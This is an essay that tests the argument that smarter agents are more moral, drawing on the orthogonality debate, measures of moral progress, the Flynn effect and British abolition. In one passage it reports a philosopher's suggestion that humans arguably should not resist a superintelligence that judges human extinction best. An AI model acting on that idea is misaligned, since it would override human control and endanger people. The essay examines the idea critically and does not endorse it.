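# Do Moral Progress and the Views of Educated People Show That Smarter Agents Are More Moral?

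## The argument that smarter agents are more moral

Some writers argue that intelligence brings good values with it, so a smarter agent, whether a person or a machine, will usually be more moral. They note that over the last few centuries, as literacy spread and people learned much more about the world, societies also abolished slavery and extended rights to women. They also claim that educated people today tend to hold better moral opinions than everyone else. The argument matters in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because it bears on whether a machine much smarter than any human would want to harm people.

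### Aaronson's version

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a compact version of the argument in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published in March 2023. He was then working for a year at the AI company OpenAI, and friends who feared that AI would destroy humanity kept asking why he was not more frightened. Part of his answer was personal. Fearing a mind because it is clever reminded him of school bullies and of dictators who persecuted intellectuals. The rest of his answer attacked the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro developed this thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. The stock example is a machine far more intelligent than Einstein that cares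 only about making paperclips.

Aaronson accepts that such a machine could exist. He rejects practical orthogonality, the stronger claim that the intelligence of agents likely to exist is a poor guide to their goals. He argues that if this claim were true, learning would only make agents better at getting what they already want, so you should welcome education for people who share your values and prefer ignorance for everyone else. But Aaronson sees knowledge as a means of moral improvement, so he concludes that he cannot accept practical orthogonality. If he is right, no one else who sees education that way can accept it either.

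His evidence is human history. He thinks education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. In his view, it widened their circles of empathy and led to the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights. He grants that the world would have been better off had A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan get nuclear weapons, never learned how to build them.

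Aaronson jokes that he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". In geometry, two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, so moving along one makes no progress along the other. If the angle is large but less than 90 degrees, moving along one makes some progress along the other, and Aaronson sees intelligence and good values in roughly this way. He says there are people with an IQ of 180 who have mastered philosophy and literature and care mostly about heroin, but that it normally took some effort to separate intelligence from good values.

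### Two forms of the orthogonality thesis

The two forms are easy to confuse. According to the in-principle form, a genius who cares only about paperclips could exist. According to the practical form, learning that someone had built a genius would tell you almost nothing about whether it would be kind. You can accept the first and reject the second, as Aaronson does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some advocates of AI safety of defending the claim that an unfriendly AI is possible, then proceeding as if they had shown it to be likely.

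Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines a third, related claim, the "strong form", on which creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than working out how to achieve that goal. In its example, an alien offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same thinking. The strong form is about how hard it is to combine intelligence with a goal, whereas practical orthogonality is about which combinations will occur. Aaronson's remark about effort comes close to denying the strong form too.

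He has since become less sure. In 2025 he previewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In the preview, which has the same title as the book, he said he did not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice. He told a reader that he still doubted strong forms of the orthogonality thesis, but that the question was huge and the answer not obvious. By September 2026 he was openly alarmed, and wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation. His 2023 argument is worth examining whatever he now thinks of the risk.

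### Sumner's version

Scott Sumner, an economist who taught at Bentley University for more than thirty years, holds a similar view on different philosophical grounds. In 2025 he and Aaronson had separate public conversations with Soares at LessOnline, a bloggers' conference in Berkeley. According to the blogger Peter McCluskey's *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), Sumner claimed there that rising intelligence has made agents more ethical and that the trend may well continue once AI is smarter than people. McCluskey guesses that Sumner was extrapolating mainly from human history. He adds that the animal kingdom would show a similar trend, since multicellular life began when single-celled organisms started to cooperate.

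McCluskey then splits the claim in two. The first part is that the beings who come to dominate the world will cooperate, partly because their ethics will be at least as advanced as ours. He gives that a better than 90% chance. The second part is that they will cooperate with humans too, and he finds the trend only weakly reassuring about this. The split is useful because a society of machines could treat its own members admirably and still leave people out.

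Sumner made the same argument in an interview at the conference, Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). He concluded from it that an AI that fails to absorb its makers' values may be more ethical as a result. For example, an AI built by Nazis would have more sympathy for Jews if it did not take on Nazi values.

The argument does not depend on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist would say that slavery was wrong even in a society where everyone approved of it. Aaronson leans toward realism, calling himself "just enough of a moral realist" to think that a superintelligence with wisdom among its goals would not harvest people for paperclips. Sumner instead follows the American philosopher Richard Rorty. In *Individual truths, democratic truths, expert truths, and market truths*, a May 2019 post on the economics site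 Econlib, he accepts Rorty's claim that there is no useful distinction between what people believe to be true and what is actually true.

In the comments under the post, Sumner explains how he can still say that a whole society is mistaken. He thinks that when somebody says the public believes something false, they probably mean that people will reject it in the long run. He treats moral and scientific claims alike in this respect. He is more confident that people in 2119 will still regard murder as wrong than that today's quantum mechanics and relativity will last the century. To find out whether eating meat is immoral, he would set up a prediction market, in which people would bet on whether the United States will ban meat from live animals by 2100. David Henderson objected that such a market could only give the probability of a ban. Sumner replied that it would still be our best guess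 at the truth.

Rorty defended moral progress in a 2006 lecture against the judge Richard Posner, who held that moralities are local systems of social control and that the modern West is not entitled to congratulate itself. Rorty (2007), in *Dewey and Posner on Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, agreed that moralities are local but denied that Posner's conclusion follows. He argued that we judge our ancestors by our own criteria because we have no others, and that we judge Aristotle's astronomy in the same way. On his account, people recently discovered that the lash is a cruel punishment, and this is true in the same way that E = mc² is. So the argument from progress does not have to start from moral realism, although "better" means something different to a realist and to a follower of Rorty.

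### The terms

Writers on this subject often move between several things that "smart" can mean, and evidence about one of them may say little about another.

- Intelligence is the general ability to learn, reason and attain goals, in any kind of agent. A machine that could learn both to play chess and to run a warehouse would have more of it than one that could learn only chess.
- Cognitive ability is what intelligence tests measure in people, such as a score of 120 on an IQ test.
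- Education is years and level of formal schooling. A lawyer usually has more of it than a carpenter, whichever of them would do better on the test.
- The informed population on an issue is the people who know the relevant facts about it, whatever their schooling. On the ethics of fishing it includes an angler who has read the research on pain in fish, and leaves out a professor who has not.

Moral progress is improvement in moral beliefs, practices, or both. A slaveholder who comes to believe slavery is wrong but frees nobody has improved only his beliefs. One who frees his slaves because hiring workers has become cheaper has improved his practices, but perhaps not his beliefs.

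### The six premises

Neither Aaronson nor Sumner sets the argument out in steps. The following reconstruction tries to include everything that a full version would need.

Premise 1: Morals have improved over the course of history.

Premise 2: Growing intelligence and knowledge caused much of that improvement.

Premise 3: Educated people, and people of higher cognitive ability, now hold better moral views than others do.

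Premise 4: Better moral views produce better conduct.

Premise 5: The moral judgement of such people therefore deserves extra trust.

Premise 6: The pattern holds for agents in general and not just for humans.

Conclusion: A more intelligent agent of any kind will tend to have better values and to act on them.

Aaronson, Sumner and Rorty all assert premise 1 but disagree about premise 2. Aaronson credits education, while Sumner, as McCluskey reports him, credits intelligence. Rorty suggests that wealth and good fortune enabled the modern West to become morally better, and compares this to how expensive new lenses enabled Galileo to defend Copernicus. Someone could share Rorty's confidence in moral progress and give intelligence little of the credit.

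Premise 3 is mostly Aaronson's. He supports it chiefly with the claim that the best scholars of the 1930s and 1940s despised Nazism. The philosopher Leonard Dung repeats that example in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), where he presents the case for a link between intelligence and morality before rejecting it. The argument is that a smarter person should, other things being equal, reason better, learn better and know more. Since moral reasoning is a kind of reasoning and moral knowledge a kind of knowledge, a smarter person should be better at those too. Dung replies that a machine could know what morality requires and have no motive to comply.

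Nobody in this group argues for premise 4 separately. Aaronson's examples of better goals are mostly changes in law and custom, so he seems to assume that conduct follows. Rorty cares mainly about practices and does not mind if philosophers never agree on the principles behind them.

It is easy to overstate how far these writers accept premise 5. Aaronson says that he resolved early on to admire, support and learn from people smarter than himself, but he does not ask for extra votes or political power for the educated. Sumner trusts markets more than experts, on moral questions as on others, and says he has no special expertise about meat or abortion. The argument can reach its conclusion without premise 5, which is about how far other people should defer, not what smart agents are like. But the premise becomes relevant again in the case of machines. Dung observes that if a superintelligence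 really did see further in ethics than we do, and judged human extinction to be for the best, then arguably we should not resist. Aaronson entertains a similar idea when he says that, in a war between humans and a superior mind, he would at least like to hear the other side.

Premise 6 extends the argument beyond people. Sumner asserts it with some caution, and Aaronson relies on it while conceding that critics will call his human comparisons irrelevant to AI. Most people seem to make this step naturally. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found that people who judge a machine to be intelligent infer that it is also morally competent, and even morally motivated.

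### Correlation, cause and guarantee

"Smarter agents are more moral" can mean that intelligence is correlated with morality, causes it or guarantees it. For example, if graduates oppose torture more often than other people do, schooling and opposition to torture are correlated, but this might only be because teenagers who already hated cruelty were more likely to go to university. If university turns some people against torture who would otherwise have accepted it, schooling is a cause. If schooling guaranteed opposition to torture, no graduate anywhere would favour it. A single graduate who favours torture would disprove the guarantee, but not the correlation or the cause.

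Aaronson describes education as an instrument, which commits him to the claim that it makes people morally better. If schooling merely picked out people who were already decent, more of it would not improve anyone.

To support a conclusion about agents in general, the argument again needs a cause as well as a correlation, and the cause can't depend on anything peculiar to humans. Practical orthogonality is a claim about how well intelligence predicts goals, so a dependable correlation across all the agents likely to exist would refute it, whatever the explanation. But the observed correlation comes from humans. To expect it in a kind of mind that nobody has observed, we need a reason why it holds in humans that also applies to that mind.

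The argument can succeed even if a brilliant and wicked agent is possible. Only a refutation of the in-principle thesis would have to show that such an agent is impossible. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange about whether goodness is a concept that a capable mind would naturally discover, the AI researcher who goes by Davidad says he once believed that being superhuman in every cognitive domain implies being superhuman at morality. He now thinks that an agent can have strategic skill without moral skill, but that in practice the most efficient way to acquire strategic skill involves learning, and correcting, nearly all human concepts, including moral ones.

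Such a tendency can have exceptions, and Aaronson allowed for them even in 2023, when he gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

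## How moral progress is measured, and why the present tends to look best

Premise 1 is that morals have improved over the course of history. The obvious way to check this is to measure how often people in the past agreed with us. People who accepted slavery, for example, score lower because we reject it. The yardstick problem is that this method always gives the present a perfect score, since we agree with ourselves about everything, and gives a lower score to anyone who differs from us, for whatever reason. The past would therefore look worse than the present even if moral opinion had changed in no particular direction.

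### A history with no direction

A hypothetical history shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a society answers a long list of yes-or-no moral questions, such as whether a creditor may imprison a debtor, and each answer has a 0.5% chance of flipping every year. The changes are random, with no tendency towards yes or no, and neither answer is better.

A question has the same answer today as it had t years ago if the answer flipped an even number of times in between, including zero. Agreement between the two sets of answers starts at 100% and falls towards 50%, the level expected for two unrelated lists of answers. With each extra year, 0.5% of the matching answers stop matching and 0.5% of the others start, so the gap between agreement and 50% shrinks by 1%. The expected agreement is therefore (1 + 0.99^t)/2, which is about 80% for 50 years ago, 68% for 100 years ago and 57% for 200 years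 ago.

On a graph, those numbers would look like two centuries of steady improvement. The improvement would seem to speed up, because the score rises by less than one point in the first decade and by nearly five in the last. People living in this random world in 1826 would have drawn the same graph for the years since 1626, and people in 2226 would give us a score of 57%.

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen suspects that moral progress could be an illusion of roughly this kind, and adds the puzzle that if we knew which of our views would turn out to be wrong, we would presumably change them now. If moral views changed at random, each of today's answers would have the same 26% chance of being different in 2100, and traders in Sumner's prediction market on meat would have no useful information. A forecaster who regularly predicted which views were about to be abandoned would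 be evidence against randomness. Gwern thinks Thomas Jefferson did this once, when he saw that slavery was on its way out while he continued to keep slaves.

### What random change would not produce

Real history differs from the invented one in ways we can check. If answers flipped at random, two countries that agreed on every question in 1926 would now agree on only about 57% of them, because each would have had its own century of flips. About four in ten of the questions that changed at all over 200 years would also have changed back at some point. Out of 100 questions, about 37 would not have changed, 37 would have changed once, and 26 would have changed at least twice.

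Michael Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) argues that the rise of the liberal outlook was not a random walk. Huemer, a philosopher, uses "liberal" broadly, for an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. He gives three reasons. First, changes on separate issues, such as war, torture and votes for women, fit together. Second, they have gone in the same direction for centuries. Third, they have reached nearly every society. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half of all countries are now. He finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way.

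This rules out the invented history, but it doesn't show improvement, because societies influence one another. If views in a powerful country change at random and other countries copy them or are forced to adopt them, all these countries will move in the same direction, even if it isn't a better one. Changes on different issues could also fit together because a single cause, such as growing wealth, loosened several old customs at once, whether or not the changes were for the better.

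### Convergence as a sign of truth

Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is correct. He compares ethics with science. Early societies held many different beliefs about the origin of the Earth, and in one ancient Egyptian account, it was the child of Sky and Moisture. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree that it formed about 4.5 billion years ago. If there are moral truths and people have some ability to find them, we should expect moral opinions to start out scattered and slowly converge, which Huemer thinks they have done.

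Huemer also describes how moral progress could have happened. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some, but not all, of their society's mistakes. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and hold more influential positions, so society shifts a little, and the next reformers start from there. Huemer expects reformers to be more intelligent and reflective than average, so his account assumes something close to premise 2.

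Another philosopher, Hanno Sauer, believes in moral progress but not in moral facts. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he asks why reasoning took so long to remove the biases, if reasoning is what removed them. People have been able to reason, and influential people have argued against bias, for a very long time, yet the liberal shift is only a few centuries old.

Sauer's more unusual objection is that people never disagreed much about morality, so there was little room for their views to converge. He cites work by Oliver Curry and colleagues, who searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing things fairly. In 99.9% of cases, the society regarded the behaviour as good. He also cites a survey of 25,863 adults in 44 countries, who all recognised the same ten basic values but ranked them differently.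 Sauer concludes that most moral disputes are really about facts. He adds that if there were moral facts, we should expect more disagreement than we find. Most people don't believe the basic truths of physics, he argues, because those truths are hard to discover and counterintuitive, whereas ethicists have discovered very little that ordinary people didn't already know.

This weakens Huemer's inference more than it weakens premise 1. A society can value fairness and still keep slaves if it thinks fairness does not apply to them. Sauer would call extending fairness to slaves a superficial change, but it is the change that matters to them. His evidence does help with the yardstick problem, because if people in the past already valued fairness, we can judge them by a standard they held themselves.

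### Consistency, and whether people change back

One way to measure moral progress is to ask whether a society's views become more consistent. Suppose a society grants its own members rights because they can reason and suffer, and then learns that foreigners reason and suffer just as much. Its own reasoning now makes it hard to justify denying foreigners rights. Random changes in a society's views would not tend to make them more consistent, so a long rise in consistency would be a sign of direction. The weakness of this measure is that people can remove an inconsistency by withdrawing concern as well as by extending it. Someone who loves dogs and eats pigs can give up pork or stop caring about dogs. And a society that openly held that only its own members matter would have no inconsistency to remove.

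Another test is to see which of two arrangements people move towards once they have tried both. If people who go from A to B rarely go back, while people who go from B to A often do, then B probably has some advantage. Sauer uses this kind of asymmetry to answer the charge that judgements of progress are circular. He says that if a society of chess players suddenly became poker players, it would be arbitrary for them to call chess inferior. He thinks moral change is more like a society in which some chess players protested and got a few poker-like rules adopted. The new rules suited more people, so the society adopted more of them and its neighbours began to copy it, though a minority still wanted the old game back.

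He also points to the Middle Ages, when more than 80 cities copied the laws of Magdeburg, under which a man was no longer liable for a murder his son had committed.

It is harder to say how often people change back. Sauer himself points out that people also convert to worse views, in reply to an argument for realism based on moral conversions. A change can also last for reasons unrelated to merit. Families that switch from a small language to a large one seldom switch back, but that doesn't make the large language more correct. Migration is also a poor guide if it reflects only the wishes of people who are free to move, as when many Europeans chose to settle in slaveholding colonies.

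So it matters who is judging, and under what conditions. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), propose that we trust a moral judgement more if the people who reached it had the relevant facts, heard opposing views and took precautions against predictable biases. They think inequality is a particularly strong source of bias. Their example, from Alexis de Tocqueville, is a letter by an aristocratic woman in pre-revolutionary France. She writes as an affectionate grandmother, then mentions in passing that the authorities have broken one of her neighbours on the wheel for protesting a tax and hanged thirteen others, which she calls a fine example.

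An advantage of this yardstick is that it doesn't name the right answers in advance. But as Buchanan and Powell acknowledge, it isn't fully independent of the progress it measures. A society that keeps women out of school will see mostly uneducated women and take this as proof that women can't be educated. To discover its mistake, it has to let some women into school, so it must already have made some of the progress it is trying to assess.

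### Counting deaths

Measurable outcomes seem to offer a way to judge moral progress that depends less on present-day values. Huemer reports that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and that in "primitive" societies other people caused an estimated 10 to 30% of all deaths. Life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900. A medieval bishop and a modern atheist would count deaths in the same way. Treating fewer deaths as better is still a value judgment, and not everyone has shared it. Huemer quotes Nietzsche's remark that a good war hallows any cause. But nearly everyone in every period has preferred not to be murdered, so this standard is about as widely shared as any.

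The figures depend heavily on whom the authorities count. Murder rates, for example, don't include animals. For 2008, the US government had confirmed 935 instances of sexual abuse in prisons and other places of detention. According to an article that Gwern quotes, the Justice Department later estimated 216,000 victims.

Better outcomes may also have little to do with anyone's morals. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, and Gwern suspects this is because no traitor could now help a foreign army invade it. He cites C. S. Lewis, who said that people who don't believe in witches deserve no moral credit for not executing them.

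Buchanan and Powell draw a distinction that fits these cases. As the philosopher Federico Bina explains it, they distinguish morally desirable change from progress in morality itself, which is an improvement in people's moral capacities. If a new vaccine saves a million children, that is a morally desirable change, but it doesn't require anyone's moral capacities to have improved.

Buchanan and Powell refuse to settle on one measure of moral progress. They count better compliance with valid moral norms, better motives, the growth of virtues, and "proper de-moralization", which means ceasing to treat something as wrong when it never was. They call the list provisional because people have often been mistaken about morality and the sources of those mistakes persist.

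Sauer prefers a broad notion of moral progress that covers every kind of social improvement, and Bina reports that Sauer considers the sharp distinction between moral progress and other improvements useless. But the distinction is useful here because the conclusion under examination is that smarter agents have better values. If surgeons and police forces produced most of the fall in murders, that fall is weak evidence that values improved.

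### The shrinking circle

Outcome figures are also behind an objection that McCluskey raises in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* He thinks the growth of cooperation is better attested than the growth of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. Cooperation shows up in fairly objective numbers such as life expectancy and GDP, the value of what a country produces. With the circle, all we do is check whether it has grown in the directions we now approve of, and it would look about as good if we had been chasing fads. McCluskey offers one trend that he doesn't approve of: during his lifetime children have lost much of their freedom to wander, as if they were zoo animals whose keepers care more about safety than happiness. (GDP has its own blind spot, since the output of a slave plantation adds to it.)

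Gwern goes further and argues that the moral circle has shrunk in several places. The gods used to be at its centre. In Herodotus, a messenger meets the god Pan on the road and reports to his city that Pan feels neglected, and the city makes amends. The dead have lost their place too. In 1379 William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, largely so that its ten chaplains and sixteen choristers would pray for his soul, and he now gets two prayers a year. Europeans burned Egyptian mummies as fuel and ground them up for paint. Snakes were once among the most common sacred animals but are now treated like any other animal.

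The natural reply is that gods and dead people have no interests, so leaving them out corrects a mistake. *Beyond the Expanding Circle: Towards a Pluralist Account of Moral Progress* similarly suggests that a bigger circle isn't always better, because moral concern can spread too far, perhaps to things with no welfare. The essay also notes that women were rarely outside the circle altogether, as a rock is, but came to count for more within it.

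Gwern thinks the reply undermines the claim it is meant to defend, because people call it progress when the circle grows but explain away any shrinkage by saying that the excluded beings never existed. The reply may well be right about Pan. But anyone who makes it is no longer claiming that more and more beings come to matter, only that people have come to care about the beings that we believe exist and have interests. That again measures progress by present-day beliefs.

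Some of Gwern's cases don't depend on questions about what exists. Judicial torture spread through parts of northern Europe under Roman rule, gave way to juries and fines, returned when states revived Roman law, and disappeared again as they liberalised. Early Roman law ordered fathers to kill deformed newborns, and later Roman law banned infanticide, with little effect. Many places have permitted abortion, then banned it, then permitted it again. Huemer found such reversals hard to think of, and they are evidence against his claim that the liberal trend has continued for millennia.

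Moral reversals are much weaker evidence against a trend over the last few centuries than against a longer one. Gwern concedes that the simple picture of progress needs cherry-picking if it covers more than about five hundred years. Sauer accepts the short timescale and compares moral progress with economic growth, which was also close to zero for most of history. But Huemer and Gwern both chose their cases already knowing the outcomes. A fair count of reversals would require fixing the list of questions before looking at how views on them changed.

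### Whether progress needs moral facts

Sauer disputes the second step of a simple argument for moral realism: there is moral progress; moral progress requires moral facts; so there are moral facts. That step is tempting because it seems fair to ask what the progress is towards, but he argues that a thing can improve without getting closer to any truth. Wheels do their job far better than they did in prehistory, and nobody would say that they have become more true.

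The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that morality's function is to make up for the limits of human altruism, which otherwise lead to conflict within the group, and that morals progress when they do this better. Buchanan and Powell object that this leaves out some of the best examples of progress, such as concern for severely disabled people and for animals, who may be unable to offer cooperation or to rebel. Sauer replies that relatives will fight on behalf of those who can't, which answers the objection for disabled children but not for animals.

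Another philosopher, Amanda Roth, proposes that progress consists in solving problems. Sauer discusses her example of teenage pregnancy and notes that forcibly sterilising every minor would end it. Roth answers that a real solution must not create worse problems, and that what counts as a solution depends on background values. That seems right, but it means we need to choose some values before we can measure progress.

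Sauer measures moral progress by well-being, equality and freedom, which he regards as interests that people everywhere share. Bina argues for a single standard, agency, meaning people's power to decide and act for themselves, and says that equality and well-being are valuable only when they increase it. The choice of standard can change whether something counts as progress. For example, the closely watched children McCluskey describes are probably safer than their grandparents were, but they have less agency.

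### How much of premise 1 survives

For a realist, premise 1 means that people have moved closer to the moral truth. The evidence shows that many societies have moved in the same direction over the last few centuries and that this wasn't chance, but a realist also needs some independent reason to think that liberal values are correct. Huemer relies on moral intuition, but the yardstick problem is a reason to doubt the intuitions of someone raised in a liberal culture. He answers that we also trust our culture about the age of the Earth without checking for ourselves. We do, but other people have checked it with instruments, and there are no such instruments for ethics. A realist can still be fairly confident that murder and torture are wrong, since they are wrong by almost every standard, but should be much less confident about the questions we argue over today. Buchanan and Powell urge the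 same caution, because even if there are moral facts, it would be remarkable if our generation had found them all.

An anti-realist has less to prove. Rorty asks only for progress by our own criteria, and by those there has plainly been progress. But this test is too easy to pass. We would also pass it if moral views had changed at random, and a society that had brought back slavery could claim, by its own criteria, to have progressed beyond the abolitionists.

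Sauer's version is more demanding and more informative. Life has got better for most human beings over the last few centuries by standards that people in the past largely shared, such as not wanting to be killed, tortured or enslaved. This part of premise 1 looks solid, and a realist can accept it too. But it is a claim about how people live, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better values, and it covers only human beings.

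## What caused the historical improvements

Premise 2 is that growing intelligence and knowledge caused much of the improvement. Its best-known defenders are the philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Singer argued that reasoning tends to make people's morals more impartial, and Pinker added that people have become measurably better at reasoning.

### The escalator of reason

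Singer set out his argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Suppose a hunter wants a bigger share of the meat. If he says only that he wants more, he gives nobody else a reason to agree. So he says that whoever killed the animal should get the most. Others can accept this reason, but it also applies to him, so he will have to take less when somebody else makes the kill. People who live together and argue about what to do get used to giving reasons like this, which don't favour anyone by name.

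At first, people may give reasons that consider only their own tribe. Then somebody asks why the tribe should matter more than the people across the river. "Because it's our tribe" is no better an answer than "because it's me", since the people across the river can say the same about theirs. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator. You may step on meaning to go a short way and find no obvious place to get off.

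In *Decline of Violence* (2011), Pinker says this argument requires reasoners to care about their own well-being and to live among others who can affect it and who understand their reasoning. In such a community, someone who says "it's bad for you to hurt me" also has to accept "it's bad for me to hurt you", because there is no logical difference between the two people. Reasoning also exposes false beliefs that people have used to excuse violence, such as the belief that Jews poison wells.

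The condition that you live among others who can affect you is hard to meet. A slaveholder hardly needs to persuade enslaved people not to hurt him, because he has a whip and armed neighbours. He can also stay consistent by saying only that he dislikes his own pain, which implies nothing about anyone else's. So even if Singer and Pinker are right, we should expect reasoning to produce the least moral progress where one group has complete power over another.

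In *Swords into Syllogisms* (2013), a critical review, Hendrickson explains that Pinker's longer account treats the escalator of reason as one of five historical forces behind the improvements, along with trade, strong states, cosmopolitanism and the growing influence of women. But Pinker thinks reason may have mattered most in the long run.

### Rising test scores

Pinker finds it puzzling that people needed thousands of years to see anything wrong with slavery. Sauer raised a similar puzzle against Huemer. Pinker answers that people may have become nicer because they have become smarter. He called this a "moral Flynn effect" in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*.

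The original Flynn effect is the rise in intelligence test scores during the twentieth century. Test companies set the average score at 100, and in the early 1980s the researcher James Flynn noticed that they kept having to make the scoring harder to keep it there, because each generation got more of the old questions right. Scores rose by about three points a decade, which adds up to about 30 points, or two standard deviations, over a century. An average teenager today would have scored about 130 by the standards of 1910.

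In Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, explains that scores rose a lot for completing abstract patterns and saying what two things have in common, but only slightly for vocabulary, arithmetic and general information. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone thinking in the newer way says that both are mammals, while someone thinking in the older way says that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The psychologist Alexander Luria found that illiterate Russian peasants weren't interested in hypothetical questions. When he told them that Germany had no camels and asked whether a certain place in Germany had any, they said that it ought to if it was big enough.

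Flynn thought that modern life had taught people to see the world through "scientific spectacles". The share of Americans in cognitively demanding jobs, such as law or medicine, rose from 3% in 1900 to 35% in 2000. Pinker also credits longer and better schooling, but he says that the gains are not in general intelligence, the common factor behind all the parts of the test. This is awkward for premise 2, because it means that people acquired some useful mental habits without becoming generally more intelligent.

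Pinker then argues that these habits lead to less violence. In his view, people who are used to hypothetical questions can more easily imagine being in another person's position, and doing so makes it harder for them to justify treating that person worse. His example is Theodore Roosevelt, who was enlightened in many ways when it came to white people, but wrote that in nine cases out of ten the only good Indian was a dead one. Pinker thinks Roosevelt never grasped something we now teach children, that there are good and bad people of every colour. To connect better reasoning to less violence, he cites studies in which people who reason better commit fewer violent crimes and hold less racist views, and others in which better-educated countries have fewer civil wars.

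Shermer is more confident than Pinker that the moral Flynn effect is real. He suggests that the skill we use to class dogs and rabbits together as mammals also lets us class black and white people together as humans. But "race" is an abstract category too, and people can also use this skill to divide humans, as nineteenth-century scientists did when they ranked the races.

The gains in test scores have since slowed or reversed in several rich countries. In Norway, where most young men took the same test for military service, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell. Younger brothers did worse than older ones, so the cause can't simply be that low-scoring families had more children. Norway nevertheless legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. Young Norwegians still scored higher than their grandfathers, so Pinker can say that they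 reasoned well enough to keep improving morally, but he can't attribute the latest improvements to rising scores, because they had already stopped rising.

### Abolition came too early

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of Britain's colonies and made its first grant for building schools. The grant was £20,000, a thousandth of what Parliament gave slave owners in compensation. School did not become compulsory in England until 1880, and the first modern intelligence test dates from 1905, after Brazil had become the last country in the Americas to end slavery. Abolition therefore can't have resulted from mass schooling or from any measured gain in test scores.

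Pinker's defenders could reply that IQ scores were rising before anyone measured them. Flynn and his colleague William Dickens suggest that the gains may have begun with the industrial revolution. But any early gains can't have been as fast as those of the twentieth century. If we extend three points a decade back to 1787, when the British campaign against the slave trade began, the average Briton would have scored about 33 on today's scale. Most people who score that low today can't live independently, let alone run a national campaign. Much slower gains can't explain why British opinion changed within a few decades. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created new political and moral values.

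Singer's explanation is consistent with the timing, because it requires people to have argued more, and with a wider range of people, but not to have scored higher on tests. The eighteenth century had newspapers, coffee houses and cheap pamphlets, and Pinker himself says that arguments against slavery and torture spread through pamphlets and pubs before they reached legislatures.

### How much could test scores explain?

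More recent changes came after mass schooling, so the better test for them is how much of the change higher cognitive ability could explain. We can estimate this roughly for support for same-sex marriage. According to Gallup, 27% of Americans thought in 1996 that the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and the figure has been around 70% since 2021.

If people's sympathy for same-sex marriage follows a bell curve, and they tell pollsters that they support it when their sympathy is above a fixed level, then a rise in support from 27% to 70% means that average sympathy rose by about 1.1 standard deviations. The fixed level went from 0.61 standard deviations above the average to 0.52 below it. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that approval of sex between adults of the same sex rose from 20% of Americans in 1990 to 60% in 2020, which is also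 a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations.

At three points a decade, test scores would have risen by 7.5 points, or half a standard deviation, between 1996 and 2021. As an illustration, if people who score one standard deviation higher are 0.2 standard deviations more sympathetic, higher scores would have raised average sympathy by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. Support would then have risen from 27% to about 30%.

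Several of these assumptions favour Pinker, including that the whole association is causal and that scores kept rising at the old rate. If we double the association to 0.4, support still reaches only 34%. For ability to account for the whole change, each standard deviation of ability would have to add more than two standard deviations of sympathy, and no correlation between individuals could be that strong.

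The estimate leaves out indirect effects. Perhaps a few very able people thought of good arguments, and everyone else picked them up without becoming any cleverer. If so, the change depends on what persuaded people, and we can learn little about that from average test scores. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), gives most of the credit to a social movement, and especially to the decision of many gay people to come out to relatives and colleagues who already trusted them.

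She and Cushing discuss Lewis Powell, a US Supreme Court justice who told one of his clerks, who was gay, that he knew no gay people. Powell cast the deciding vote in 1986 to uphold a state law against gay sex. He was highly educated and presumably very intelligent, but that didn't help him learn what his clerk had kept from him.

### Did Britain give up slavery for money?

Historians have studied abolition more closely than any of Aaronson's other examples of moral progress. It also happened quickly. Philosophers from Aristotle to Aquinas had accepted slavery, and even the Quakers, who later led the opposition, owned and traded slaves until about 1760. Britain became the leading slave trader of the eighteenth century. Yet in 1788 about a fifth of Manchester's population signed a petition against the trade, and in 1833 about a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery.

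If Britain ended slavery because it was no longer profitable, there was no moral improvement for intelligence to explain. The historian Eric Williams made the classic case for this economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the sugar colonies declined after the American War of Independence, and that growing industries had no use for the monopolies and duties that sustained the colonies.

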